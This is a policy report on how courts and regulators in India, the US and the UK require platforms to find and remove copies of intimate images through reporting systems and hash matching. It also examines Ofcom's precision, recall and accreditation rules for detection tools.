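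In 2022 Meta told the Board that it was working on a single measure of accuracy for its banks. The measure it later published covers all its enforcement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company estimates precision from samples of the content it acted on. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta added that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of what users posted. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that limit would still allow hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

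By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Short failures may not show up in these averages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that for a very brief period in late 2025 a bug more than doubled false positives, while the overall rate of mistakes otherwise held steady.

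A bad entry affects this average very little. If the cartoon had caused 49,000 wrongful removals, the upper end of the estimate from appeals, they would be about 0.05 percent of 100 million. The average also doesn't show how precision differs between policies, which the Board had wanted to know. If nine tenths of Facebook's removals were 99 percent correct and the remaining tenth, concerning dangerous organisations, were only 19 percent correct, Meta would still report 91 percent.

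## Copies of intimate images: the Delhi High Court order and the US Take It Down Act

The Colombian cartoon should never have entered Meta's database, but an intimate image posted without consent nearly always belongs in one. Few people have a lawful reason to repost such an image, so blocking every copy suppresses much less lawful speech than blocking copies of a political cartoon. India and the United States both require online services to act on these copies, but the breadth of the duty differs greatly. A judge in Delhi ordered search engines to keep a reported image out of their results permanently. The US Congress required platforms to remove a reported image and its "known identical copies" within 48 hours, and did not mention copies that appear later.

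### The case of Mrs X

In the Delhi High Court's *Mrs X v. Union of India and Ors* (2023), the judge withheld the petitioner's name to protect her from stigma. According to her petition, a man she had met through social media took explicit pictures of her and copied from her phone others she had taken for her husband. He demanded money and threatened to publish the pictures. When she could no longer pay, he posted them on pornographic sites and on a YouTube channel he had opened in her name.

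Mrs X complained to Google, Microsoft, YouTube and Vimeo, and through a government website, but the images stayed up. She went to court in August 2021 and reported a month later that the images kept reappearing. Google said in October that it had removed the images from YouTube and the web addresses she had supplied from its search results, but that people could still find the images through other search engines.

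In March 2022 the police arrested the man and a woman, and found more than 83,000 explicit pictures of various women on one laptop. By then the petition had served its immediate purpose, but Justice Subramonium Prasad kept the case open so that other victims would not have to return to the authorities for every new copy. He ordered Google and Microsoft to disclose what technology they had to keep removed material from reappearing, and whether they could remove it without being given specific web addresses.

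### What the judge ordered

India's IT Rules of 2021 gave online services 24 hours from a complaint to act against nude or sexual images of the complainant, including manipulated ones. Google argued that a complaint covers only the specific web addresses it lists. On 26 April 2023, Justice Prasad held that it covers every copy of an image that the victim has already reported. He called it unconscionable to make victims search the internet for each address.

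He directed search engines to:

- use existing hash-matching technology, along the lines of the tool Meta built for StopNCII, a service through which adults register hashes of their intimate images;
- give a victim who obtains a takedown order a unique token, so that if the image resurfaces she can have it removed without supplying addresses or going back to court;
- meet the deadlines in the IT Rules without exception, or lose their protection from liability.

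For the long term, he suggested an encrypted platform, run by a trusted third party, where victims could register images so that services would automatically remove matches.

The judge also accepted the companies' warning that compulsory proactive filtering could damage free speech, with consequences "far worse and dictatorial". He reconciled this with his directions by holding that a filter is not proactive if it starts after a report, because it is only acting on that report. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it treated the search for one defamatory post as a specific case. But the CJEU required a court to have examined the post first, whereas under the Delhi order a victim's complaint is enough to start a lasting search for an image that no judge has seen.

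The directions apply to search engines but not to the hosting sites. The judge considered this worthwhile because people can hardly find a page without a search result or its exact address.

### Google's and Microsoft's objections

Google compared its search engine to a library catalogue, which shows where a book is but cannot take it off the shelf. It argued that automated tools cannot detect consent, that people can easily modify a picture to escape detection, and that its index consists of keywords and addresses, which a computer cannot assess for content. Microsoft said its search engine, Bing, had no technology for finding intimate images automatically. Image scanning existed, it said, but using it for this purpose would require a shared database, common standards and software interfaces, which Microsoft was developing with other companies. It added that the government had dropped a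 2018 draft rule requiring all services to filter, and had kept only a duty on large social media companies to "endeavour" to do so.

Justice Prasad called the claim that the companies lacked the technology "patently false". He relied on Google's affidavit, which described hash matching against child sexual abuse material, and on Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

The objection about consent is strong against a classifier that looks for unreported images, because nothing in a picture shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication. It is much weaker against matching, since the victim has already said that she did not agree. But it becomes serious again if the same picture is lawful elsewhere. If a performer sells a photograph on one site and reports a stolen copy on another, the hash of the stolen copy also matches the lawful one.

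The judge's evidence on feasibility shows that Google can match files on its own services, but not how well a search engine can match pictures across billions of other people's pages. The judgment contains no error rate for either task. A longer list of images would also produce more false matches. Suppose a search engine makes one false match in every ten million comparisons. If it checked a billion pictures against a single image, it would wrongly hide about 100 of them. With a register of 10,000 images, it would wrongly hide about a million, unless reviewers checked the matches, and the directions do not mention reviewers.

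The judge's wording suggests a narrower filter. He described Meta's tool as taking down "identical" images, and he proposed that the future platform use cryptographic hashes, which miss compressed copies. The Delhi duty may therefore last indefinitely but cover only unchanged files.

### The appeals and India's shorter deadlines

Google and Microsoft appealed. On 9 May 2024, two judges of the Delhi High Court closed the appeals in *Google LLC v. Mrs X & Ors* (2024) without deciding whether the directions were lawful or feasible. They told the companies to put their technical arguments to Justice Prasad in a petition for review, and allowed them to revive the appeals if unhappy with the result. The companies still maintained that they could not find copies unless they were given the web addresses. According to Udayavani's *HC asks Google, Microsoft to seek review of ruling*, Google asked for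 protection from coercive action, and the judges replied that nobody had taken any so far.

The same problem arose in a Madras High Court case. A lawyer's former partner had uploaded private videos of her, and the IT ministry had them removed after a court order of 9 July 2025. She told the court that they were back on 39 websites within days, according to BOOM's *Madras HC Seeks MeitY Steps To Curb Spread Of Non-Consensual Images*. The court told the ministry to propose a better procedure. According to IndiaLaw's *Delete. Block. Report. Repeat No More*, the court also required search engines to use hash matching and tokens, as in Delhi.

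The ministry's procedure, published that November, requires removal within 24 hours of a report, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Issues Standard Operating Procedure to Curtail Dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). Storyboard18's *Govt tightens NCII takedown norms, makes intermediaries directly accountable* reports that services must also send the hashes of removed images to the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, which keeps a database meant to stop them reappearing. Search engines must drop the images from their results, and domain registrars must help make the websites inaccessible. The database resembles the register that Justice Prasad had suggested, except that a centre under the Home Ministry runs it instead of an independent third party.

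India then gave services two hours to remove intimate images posted without consent and three hours to act on other unlawful content, starting 20 February 2026 (Aryan 2026, *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline*). The old limits were 24 and 36 hours (Mondaq, *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*). Companies that offer tools for making synthetic media must also use technical measures to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful images, including intimate ones (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3‑hour takedown for illegal content*).

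A two-hour deadline leaves little time for checking. Suppose 600 complaints arrive at once and a service has 20 reviewers, who each decide ten an hour. They would need three hours. Reviewers could decide every complaint in time under the old rule, but under the new one 200 would still be waiting at the deadline, and the service would have to either miss it or remove those images without reviewing them.

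### The Take It Down Act

Legal protection for victims started out weaker in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from civil claims over what their users post. Victims therefore often relied on copyright, which works only if they own the picture, typically because they took it themselves.

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. According to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a platform must let victims or their representatives request removal, tell users clearly how to do so, and remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. These duties apply to websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for user-generated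 content. Search engines, which the Delhi order targeted, do not obviously fit that description.

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify and remove "known identical copies" of a reported image. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act does not define "reasonable" or explain how to measure it.

The phrase falls short of stay-down mainly because the duty begins with a request and has a 48-hour deadline, and the Act does not expressly require the platform to check later uploads. If somebody posts the picture again on the third day, it is safest for the victim to assume that she has to file a new request. A platform that puts the hash on a blocklist does more than the Act clearly requires.

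"Known" is also an odd word to use with "identify", since a platform does not need to identify copies it already knows about. If the duty covers only copies that staff have noticed, a platform that never searches has little to remove. "Reasonable efforts to identify" may instead require a search that compares the reported image with everything on the service. This second reading gives the phrase a purpose, but a platform with a tight budget could argue for the first.

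"Identical" determines how much such a search would find:

| What somebody posts | Same file? | Usual result with a perceptual hash | "Identical"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported file, unchanged | Yes | Match | Yes |
| The picture after an app has compressed it | No | Match | To the eye, but not as a file |
| The picture with a large crop or wide border | No | Often missed | Doubtful |
| Another picture from the same set | No | No match | No |
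| A new AI image made from the same photograph | No | Usually no match | No |

The second row matters most in practice because many services compress the pictures that people save and repost. A platform that used only cryptographic hashes could say that it had removed every identical copy while leaving many of these compressed copies online. Law firms also paraphrase the duty inconsistently. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes it as removing the image "and duplicates".

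No form of copy matching solves the growing problem in the last row, because each generated image is new. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), an analysis of AI-made sexualised images on X, found that most of the confirmed conversations targeted a single person. It recommends that platforms find ways to detect repeated targeting of the same person, which would help when the images keep changing.

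### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) describes the duty in the Act's own terms, as removing the image and known identical copies within 48 hours. According to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), a violation can cost a platform $53,088 in civil penalties, and victims can complain through a website about platforms that respond slowly or have no request process.

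National Law Review reports that the FTC wrote to platforms before the deadline, asking for forms that people without an account can use. The letter also reportedly suggested a tracking number for each request, so that the victim, the platform and the police can refer to the same case. Neither measure concerns the technology for finding copies.

In May the FTC also warned twelve "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, to comply or face legal action (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026)). The FTC's template letter gives a company 48 hours to contact the agency and discuss its plans. It also cites a 2018 case in which the agency alleged that publishing people's intimate images and personal details without consent broke general consumer protection law, so the agency had some power over such sites before the Act.

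### What thirteen victims described

Qiwei and colleagues describe what it is like to use a request-based system. Between April and August 2025 they interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had reported intimate images of themselves to online platforms. Five had been minors at the time of the abuse. The interviews lasted 106 minutes on average, and a consultant trained in crisis counselling took part in each one.

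The sample is small, leaves out people who gave up before reporting anything, and includes people the researchers chose because they had dealt with many platforms, so it cannot show how often reporting fails. All the interviews took place before the Act's removal duty came into force. But the interviewees describe in detail where the reporting process fails.

Of the ten participants whose reporting time is given in the study, three finished within about 12 hours and seven needed between several months and three years. Two more were still reporting when the researchers spoke to them. One woman's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then so many people had shared and downloaded it that removal hardly helped. Others got no reply, or an automated one. Instagram told a woman that accounts using her nude photographs as a profile picture did not violate its rules.

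Re-uploading often undid successful reports. One participant asked Google to remove links to a site that hosted their stolen pictures, and the site uploaded the pictures again. The participant filled out the form four to six times, roughly every 48 to 72 hours, and sometimes a picture was back after a day. Each time they had to find the pictures, take screenshots and submit them. Justice Prasad wanted to end almost exactly this situation.

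A simple calculation shows what different duties would change. Suppose somebody posts the same image again 24 hours after each removal or blocked attempt, the victim reports it at once, and the platform uses its whole deadline. Over 30 days, the average results would be:

| Rule | Requests the victim files | Hours the image is online |
|---|---|---|
| Removal in 48 hours | 10 | 480 |
| Removal in 2 hours | 28 | 55 |
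| Removal in 48 hours, with a filter that stops 80% of re-uploads | 4 | 206 |
| Removal in 2 hours, with the same filter | 6 | 12 |

India's shorter deadline cuts the time the image is online by almost 90%, but the victim has to file nearly three times as many requests because each quick removal leads to another upload. Only the filter reduces the victim's work. The example leaves out the time the victim would need to notice each copy, so in reality the copies would stay online longer.

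Some participants asked for such filters. One had learned that Tumblr used hash matching against child abuse images but not for pictures of adults, and concluded that the company had decided which victims mattered. An earlier audit of X suggests that technology had little to do with the delays. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* reports that images the auditors flagged as non-consensual nudity were still up three weeks later, while X promptly removed images they flagged for copyright infringement. Platforms face legal risk if they ignore copyright complaints, so there is good reason to expect the Act's penalties to speed up removal.

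### False requests and removal without checking

The same penalties put lawful posts at risk. A valid request under the Act needs a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement of a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. A stranger, rival or angry former partner can write such a statement about a picture that its subject published willingly. The platform has 48 hours to decide and cannot tell from the picture alone whether the subject consented.

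The Take It Down Act's incentives all favour removal. If each ignored request counts as one violation, wrongly rejecting 100 valid requests could cost a platform more than $5.3 million. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. It also has no counter-notice procedure like the one in US copyright law, so a user whose lawful picture is removed depends on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

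Overblocking could also extend beyond individual removal requests. In 2018 Congress passed two laws, together called SESTA-FOSTA, that made platforms liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Tumblr responded by banning all nudity. Qiwei and colleagues report that the ban removed the pictures of the woman who had spent years trying to get them taken down. But for several participants, including her, sharing intimate images by choice was part of their recovery, and the researchers regard the ban as a collective punishment that also harmed sex workers. Victims of intimate image abuse can therefore have their own lawful speech blocked when platforms remove too much.

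The case for fast removal is that a platform can restore a lawful picture it hid for a few days, but if it leaves an abusive one up for that long, people may copy it to sites that will never take it down. The woman whose picture spread from Tumblr wanted platforms to hide a reported image immediately and review it afterwards. Justice Prasad similarly reasoned that these images should be treated differently from defamation and copyright because they cause more harm and keeping them online serves no public interest. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026), a white paper from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, compares reporting on seven major platforms and finds the systems opaque and inconsistent. It argues that without clear changes in how platforms design these systems, the burden stays on survivors.

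This argument justifies hiding a picture quickly, but it doesn't justify refusing to hear the uploader later. One of the interviewed victims wanted a signed statement from the person pictured to be enough to start a removal, but she also wanted the accused uploader to have a chance to respond, to prevent abuse of the process. Her proposal is close to a counter-notice, which the Act lacks. A counter-notice would need care, since under the copyright procedure the abuser can learn who filed the report.

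A false request also does more harm under a broader duty. Under the US rule, it removes one image and perhaps the copies already on that platform. Under the Delhi directions, the image would stay out of search results until somebody corrected the entry, much as Meta's software kept removing the cartoon. India's rules let services develop safeguards against misuse of some complaints but do not require any. A court order is a better basis for a permanent block than an unchecked complaint, because a judge has at least looked at the image. A platform could also act quickly and still guard against false requests by hiding the image on request and making the block permanent only after a person had reviewed it.

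### The NCMEC service for minors' images

A free American service, also called Take It Down, offers something closer to stay-down without any legal duty. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it for people whose nude or sexual images date from before they turned 18. People whose images date from adulthood have to use StopNCII instead.

According to NCMEC's *Take It Down*, the user selects a picture or video, and the software computes a hash on the user's own device. The image never leaves the device, and the user can remain anonymous. NCMEC adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms, which scan their services for matches. A teenager who is being threatened can register a picture before anyone posts it, which the Take It Down Act's removal process does not allow.

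The service covers only the public or unencrypted platforms of companies that have agreed to take part. NCMEC describes the hash as a way to find an "exact copy", so altered versions may escape detection, and it warns that platforms may have limited ability to remove what is already online. Nobody at NCMEC sees the picture, so the first person who can check that it belongs on the list is a reviewer at a platform that finds a match. NCMEC also tells users not to share the picture themselves after registering it, because a match does not reveal who is posting and a platform might block their account.

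## The United Kingdom's hash-matching code and accuracy standards

NCMEC's list works only on platforms that volunteer to use it. In the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom decided on 18 May 2026 that certain services should compare what their users post with a database of hashes of adults' intimate images, a measure backed by fines. Ofcom had consulted on this measure in June 2025 together with other safety measures, and confirmed it ahead of the rest. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) cites evidence that the harm is growing and that generative AI tools are increasing it.

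The measure is a recommendation in a code of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023, so a service may choose another method. But a service without hash matching must prove that it curbs these images by "other equally effective means", according to Ofcom (2026). Companies that fail in their duties can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

### Which services the measure covers

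The measure has the label ICU C14, and its text appears in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which the government laid before Parliament in June. It applies to services on which users can generate, upload or share photographs, videos or other pictures. Whether a particular service has to act depends on its risk, its type and its size:

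| Risk of intimate image abuse | Services covered |
|---|---|
| High | Pornography services and file-sharing services of any size, and other services with more than 700,000 monthly active UK users |
| Medium | Large services only |

A small discussion forum where people trade stolen pictures could fall outside the measure even if it is high-risk, because it is neither a pornography site nor a file-sharing service.

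ICU C14 also covers only material that users communicate publicly. It therefore excludes pictures sent in private chats, although Ofcom considers instant messaging and adult sites the two sectors most exposed to this abuse. A parallel measure, ICS C8, applies to certain search services. Ofcom could include search engines from the start, whereas India's courts had to reach them through a lawsuit.

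A service in scope should check the material it already holds within a reasonable time. It should check new material before UK users can see it, or as soon as practicable afterwards, so the measure does not strictly require blocking at upload. It should use perceptual hashes, but cryptographic matching is enough for video if the service's hash database does not support perceptual matching for video. Any re-encoded copy of a video will then get through.

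### From the victim's phone to a blocked upload

Ofcom wants services to use a hash database at least as good as StopNCII, which it describes as the leading one. SWGfL, a British online safety organisation, runs both StopNCII and the Revenge Porn Helpline.

Suppose a woman's former partner threatens to publish a nude photograph of her. She selects the photograph in StopNCII, which computes its hash on her phone and adds only the hash to the database, as NCMEC's service for minors does. The photograph stays on her phone, so SWGfL's staff never see it.

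An adult site that uses the database now has the hash. The former partner uploads a copy of the photograph that a messaging app has compressed, so the site's software computes a slightly different hash. If the two hashes differ in 10 of 256 digits and the site accepts up to 30 differences, the software reports a match.

Nobody has checked that the hash represents an intimate image shared without consent, so Ofcom would call it an "unverified hash". A "verified hash" is one that somebody determined to be of intimate image abuse when it entered the database. The first time an unverified hash produces a match, the service should treat the match as grounds for suspicion and review the picture before deciding whether to remove it. Here the reviewer sees a nude photograph that its subject has apparently registered, and the site takes it down.

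The former partner tries again the next day from a new account. This is the second match, so the site may treat the picture as illegal and remove it without another review if it is confident enough in its matching. Otherwise, it should review this upload too. A site that compares pictures before publication can block the second copy before anyone sees it.

Reviewing a picture once guards against the error that kept the Colombian cartoon in Meta's database. If someone registers a politician's holiday snapshot as an intimate image, the first reviewer should notice. This takes little work, since a picture that people upload 1,000 times needs one compulsory review instead of 1,000.

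The safeguard has a gap, however. If the software's first match confuses the woman's photograph with somebody's beach picture, the reviewer clears the beach picture, and the service has completed its compulsory review without anyone looking at a real copy of the registered photograph. Under ICU C14, the next match then needs no review if the service trusts its software. A careful service would keep reviewing until a person had confirmed one true copy, because a false first match ought to lower its confidence in the software, but the measure does not state this explicitly.

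A second weakness concerns consent. Ofcom's draft guidance on human review implies that a service can leave the first check to software that determines whether a picture is intimate. That software would catch a wrongly registered holiday snapshot, but not a performer's own lawful nude photographs that a rival has registered. Most human reviewers would miss those too, because a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented. Ofcom asks services to consider how a mistake would affect the uploader, including lost subscriptions and advertising revenue, and how quickly they can reverse it. That should lead a site on which performers earn a living to review more matches, but Ofcom sets no minimum.

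### Removing wrong entries

When a service determines that a hash does not represent intimate image abuse, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from any database it uses. The service can determine this by looking at the original picture, if it has it, or at an upload that matched by cryptographic hash, since the file must then be the same. It can also rely on any other reasonable belief.

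Perceptual matches need more care than exact ones. When a perceptual match flags a harmless picture, the database entry may be wrong, or the entry may be correct and only the match wrong. Deleting the hash in the second case would remove a victim's protection. ICU C14 therefore lets a reviewer judge the entry from the picture alone only if the service reasonably believes that the two hashes match exactly. Meta's appeals process in the cartoon case failed to distinguish wrong entries from wrong matches.

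The measure is also stricter than it looks for services that wrongly listed a popular picture. Most copies will have slightly different hashes because they have passed through some app, so a reviewer might clear many of them without ever seeing an exact match. The service would then have to rely on its reasonable belief, which 210 successful appeals in a row would surely justify. The measure sets no deadline for acting on that belief, and a service using StopNCII does not control the list. It can ask SWGfL to drop an entry, but other services may go on matching it until SWGfL does so.

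When a service learns of intimate image abuse that is missing from its hash database, it should also take reasonable steps to add the hash. Once a victim reports a picture and the service removes it, later copies should then produce a match, which gives an ordinary complaint a stay-down effect. The US Take It Down Act, by contrast, does not expressly require platforms to check later uploads.

### Precision, recall and the six-monthly review

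ICU C14 is unusual among the duties in this field because it refers to precision and recall by name. A service should set its software to strike "an appropriate balance" between them, and should take three things into account:

- how great the risk is on the service, including any information about how common these images are there;
- what proportion of the detected items are false positives;
- how well the service's other systems catch those false positives.

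The second factor is one minus precision, which is the share of the service's removals that would be mistakes if nobody checked them.

The first factor matters because the same software performs differently on different services. If a filter has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, about 90 percent of its flags are correct on an adult site where one upload in 1,000 is a registered image. On a photo-storage service where one upload in 100,000 is a registered image, only about 9 percent are correct. With these settings, the adult site could reasonably remove most matches automatically, but the storage service could not.

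A service should review its settings at least every six months and keep a written record of how it struck the balance, what information it considered and what it changed. The compulsory check applies to the first match with an unverified hash "at that configuration of the technology", so a service that changes its match threshold must repeat the checks. If 5,000 unverified hashes have already produced matches, a small adjustment could require up to 5,000 new checks. Repeating them is sensible because a looser threshold matches different pictures, but the extra work also gives services a reason to keep a poor threshold.

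Under Ofcom's guidance on human review, reviewers should also look at items the software did not flag, such as those that users reported or that turned up in samples. A service that did this well would learn something about its recall, which most companies' published figures leave out and which neither YouTube's dispute data nor Meta's appeals can show.

Ofcom does not specify how many items a service should sample or the minimum acceptable recall or precision. ICU C14 also does not require services to publish their written records. Two services could therefore strike very different balances between precision and recall without their users knowing, even if both kept proper records.

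### Criticism from victims and from free-speech lawyers

Some survivors think the measure requires too little of platforms. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, one critic describes people with post-traumatic stress who are "expected to find images of themselves" and then face an investigation, which prolongs the ordeal. Campaigners told the broadcaster that the burden will stay on women until platforms have to prevent the material from appearing.

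Hash matching only partly addresses this complaint. A victim who has registered a picture no longer has to hunt for copies of it on services that use the database, but she must first know that the picture exists and have a copy to register. Refuge, Britain's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, warns about hidden cameras and deepfakes. In both cases the abuser may hold the only copy, so the victim has nothing to hash until the picture surfaces. Each new image an abuser makes with AI also needs its own entry. Refuge nevertheless supports hash matching because it can stop an image at upload, before the harm occurs.

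The other line of criticism concerns lawful speech. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Graham Smith (2025), the internet lawyer who wrote about the Austrian case, examines Ofcom's June 2025 proposals. He argues that the Online Safety Act's preventive duties are the kind of general monitoring obligation that the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits. He adds that any duty to automatically detect and block content affects users' freedom of expression, so it has to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, including its requirement that rules be clear and certain.

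Smith's complaint about vagueness mainly concerned a separate proposal for larger platforms to research tools for detecting fraud and other offences and decide for themselves whether to use them. Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection in November 2026 and plans to consult again on other harms. Hash matching is much more definite because the software looks for listed pictures rather than a type of behaviour. Still, users cannot predict from the phrase "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" how similar a lawful picture must be to a listed one before a service removes it. The search also starts from a hash that no court has examined, which goes beyond what the CJEU approved in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.

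Ofcom says the measure protects freedom of expression and privacy through the first-match review, human checks, removal of wrong entries, six-monthly reviews and a written record, along with users' rights to complain and appeal. These safeguards protect users better than a Delhi-style token, which requires no reviewer. They work less well against malicious entries than careless ones, because the uploader has no chance before an appeal to say that the person in the picture consented.

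### The September deadline and the first investigations

The measures came into force on 30 September 2026. On 9 September, Ofcom had opened an enforcement programme focused on adult and instant messaging services. SWGfL works with Ofcom on the programme and has an obvious interest in the outcome, since it describes StopNCII as the most efficient and effective way for platforms to comply.

Ofcom announced investigations into the providers of two adult services in a 26 October update to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). It did not name them because of the nature of the sites. Ofcom is examining whether they use proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse, reduce the risk of it, and remove it quickly. By the time of the update, it had contacted 25 high-risk services. Several were installing StopNCII's matching system, and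 several others had blocked visitors from the UK.

A service that blocks all UK users satisfies Ofcom, but the block does little for a victim in the UK because her photograph stays visible everywhere else, including to people she knows abroad. UK users also lose access to all the lawful material on the site, which is far more than matching errors would remove. Ofcom says it continues to monitor these blocks but has not published the number or size of the services that chose them.

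A change in the law will also require platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, the same limit as in the United States. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on adding this requirement to its codes. A platform that follows both this rule and the hash-matching code would remove the reported copy within 48 hours and use its hash to catch later copies.

### The November extension

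Ofcom's codes have recommended hash matching against known child sexual abuse material since December 2024, and on 16 November 2026 the government laid further changes to them before Parliament. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Murray (2026), explained that the new text covers pornography services that host users' uploads. It also recommends hash matching against terrorist material and tools that can recognise uncatalogued child abuse images. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. In *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, Martin (2026) expects that to happen in February 2027.

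Recognising uncatalogued images requires a classifier and goes beyond stay-down. Martin reports that this duty falls on large platforms and covers only what users share publicly. Ofcom said it has no power to make companies scan people's own devices and had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images.

That confidence makes the terrorism measure harder to defend. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the responsible department, presents the measure as a simple extension of the same technology, which lets a platform remove a match "without anyone having to see it first". This spares staff from seeing known child abuse images, but deleting every matched terrorist video unseen would put war evidence like the Syrian footage at risk.

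Small services also object to the cost. Baker (2026), of the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, wrote that the terrorism measure applies to all file-sharing platforms and many small ones will have to install matching software, block the UK, or ignore the fines and wait for Ofcom to seek a court order blocking them. The response to the intimate image measure suggests this fear is realistic, since several of the services Ofcom contacted have already blocked British visitors.

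### Standards for an accredited tool

The codes let a service choose its own software. Under the Online Safety Act, however, Ofcom can also issue a technology notice, which orders a particular company to use a particular kind of accredited tool against terrorist or child sexual abuse content. For terrorism, the notice can cover only public posts, but for child sexual abuse it can extend to private messages. Ofcom can instead order a company to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable tool for child sexual abuse content.

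Because the power is so intrusive, the Act requires any such tool to meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the Secretary of State approves after taking Ofcom's advice. The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA (child sexual exploitation and abuse) content*. Martin reported in November that Ofcom had not yet announced any accredited tool, so no technology notice could require one.

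The name suggests a number, such as no more than one false match in a million. Ofcom's draft of 8 May contained no such limit. Under Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026), a developer submits evidence in answer to a list of questions, and an assessor grades each answer:

- 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive;
- 1 point if it has notable limitations;
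- 0 points if the required evidence is missing or appears to be misleading.

The questions belong to 16 objectives, grouped under four principles. Technical performance covers measures of accuracy and the quality of test data. Fairness covers bias and whether people can understand the tool's decisions. Robustness covers security, reliability and resistance to manipulation, and maintainability covers updates and quality checks. The score for an objective or a principle is

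score = 100 × points awarded ÷ (5 × number of questions).

To pass, a tool must score at least 80 on the performance metrics objective, 40 on every other objective, and 60 on every principle and overall. The overall score weights the first three principles at 30 percent each and maintainability at 10 percent.

The first part is the strict one. Performance metrics must include the false positive rate, and the developer must show that it used the results to decide whether the tool was suitable for its intended setting. Points, however, are awarded for the evidence. One developer might document thoroughly that its tool wrongly flags one harmless picture in a million, and another might document a rate of one in a thousand just as thoroughly. An assessor could consider the second rate too high to show that the tool is suitable, but the draft did not specify a threshold.

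### A worked example

Imagine a company that wants accreditation for a hash-matching tool, and suppose every objective has five questions. Each answer with notable limitations then costs 16 points, so one such answer gives a score of 84, two give 68 and three give 52. The assessor awards these scores:

| Principle | Scores for its objectives | Score for the principle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 84, 68, 52, 52 | 64.0 | 30% |
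| Fairness | 68, 52, 68 | 62.7 | 30% |
| Robustness | 84, 68, 52, 68, 52 | 64.8 | 30% |
| Maintainability | 68, 68, 52, 52 | 60.0 | 10% |

The first score, 84, is for performance metrics and clears the mark of 80. Every other objective clears 40, every principle reaches 60, and the overall score is

0.3 × 64.0 + 0.3 × 62.7 + 0.3 × 64.8 + 0.1 × 60.0 = 63.4.

The tool passes, although 37 of the company's 80 answers had notable limitations. One more weak answer on performance metrics would lower that objective's score to 68 and cause the whole application to fail, even though the technical performance principle would still score exactly 60.

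The overall pass mark has no practical effect, because a tool that scores at least 60 on each of the four principles must also have a weighted average of at least 60. Whether a tool passes therefore depends on the minimum scores of 80 for performance metrics and 60 for each principle.

The pass mark of 40 for a single objective is lenient. If an objective has five questions, a developer can pass it with two excellent answers and three blanks. The same mark applies to the objective on threats, which covers manipulated inputs, misunderstandings of context and deliberate attempts to get around the tool. Because the draft set no maximum for evasion, a developer could report results as bad as PhotoDNA's or as good as PDQ's in the tests by Madden and colleagues. A developer with a weak score on threats needs stronger scores elsewhere in robustness to reach the pass mark for that principle, but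 good incident handling can make up for poor resistance to altered pictures.

### Why Ofcom relied on audits

Ofcom consulted in December 2024 on independent performance testing, in which it or an outside assessor would run the tools. It then advised the government to rely on audits, and MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected compulsory independent testing.

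Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026), which responds to the consultation, describes practical problems with independent testing. All tools of one type would have had to be run on the same collection of images. The National Crime Agency thought that a shared collection including real abuse images would build trust, but asked who could legally supply, check and store it. Ofcom noted that these tools mostly scan harmless material, so a realistic collection would have to be mostly harmless too, and Ofcom would have had to decide the proportion. Google pointed out that companies and countries define terrorist content differently.

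X wanted tools tested on its own platform instead of on an imagined service. Ofcom replied that it accredits a tool before it knows which company might have to use it. If it later considers issuing a notice to a company, it can have the tool tested for compatibility with that company's service. This second test could be more informative than the first because a tool's real error rate depends on the service, but Ofcom will commission it only where it thinks that appropriate.

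In response to the consultation on how accreditation would work, Cyacomb suggested that Ofcom might accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom insisted on assessing each product, because otherwise nobody would have checked that a particular developer had taken steps to make its tool accurate. PhotoDNA and PDQ perform differently under attack, which supports that decision.

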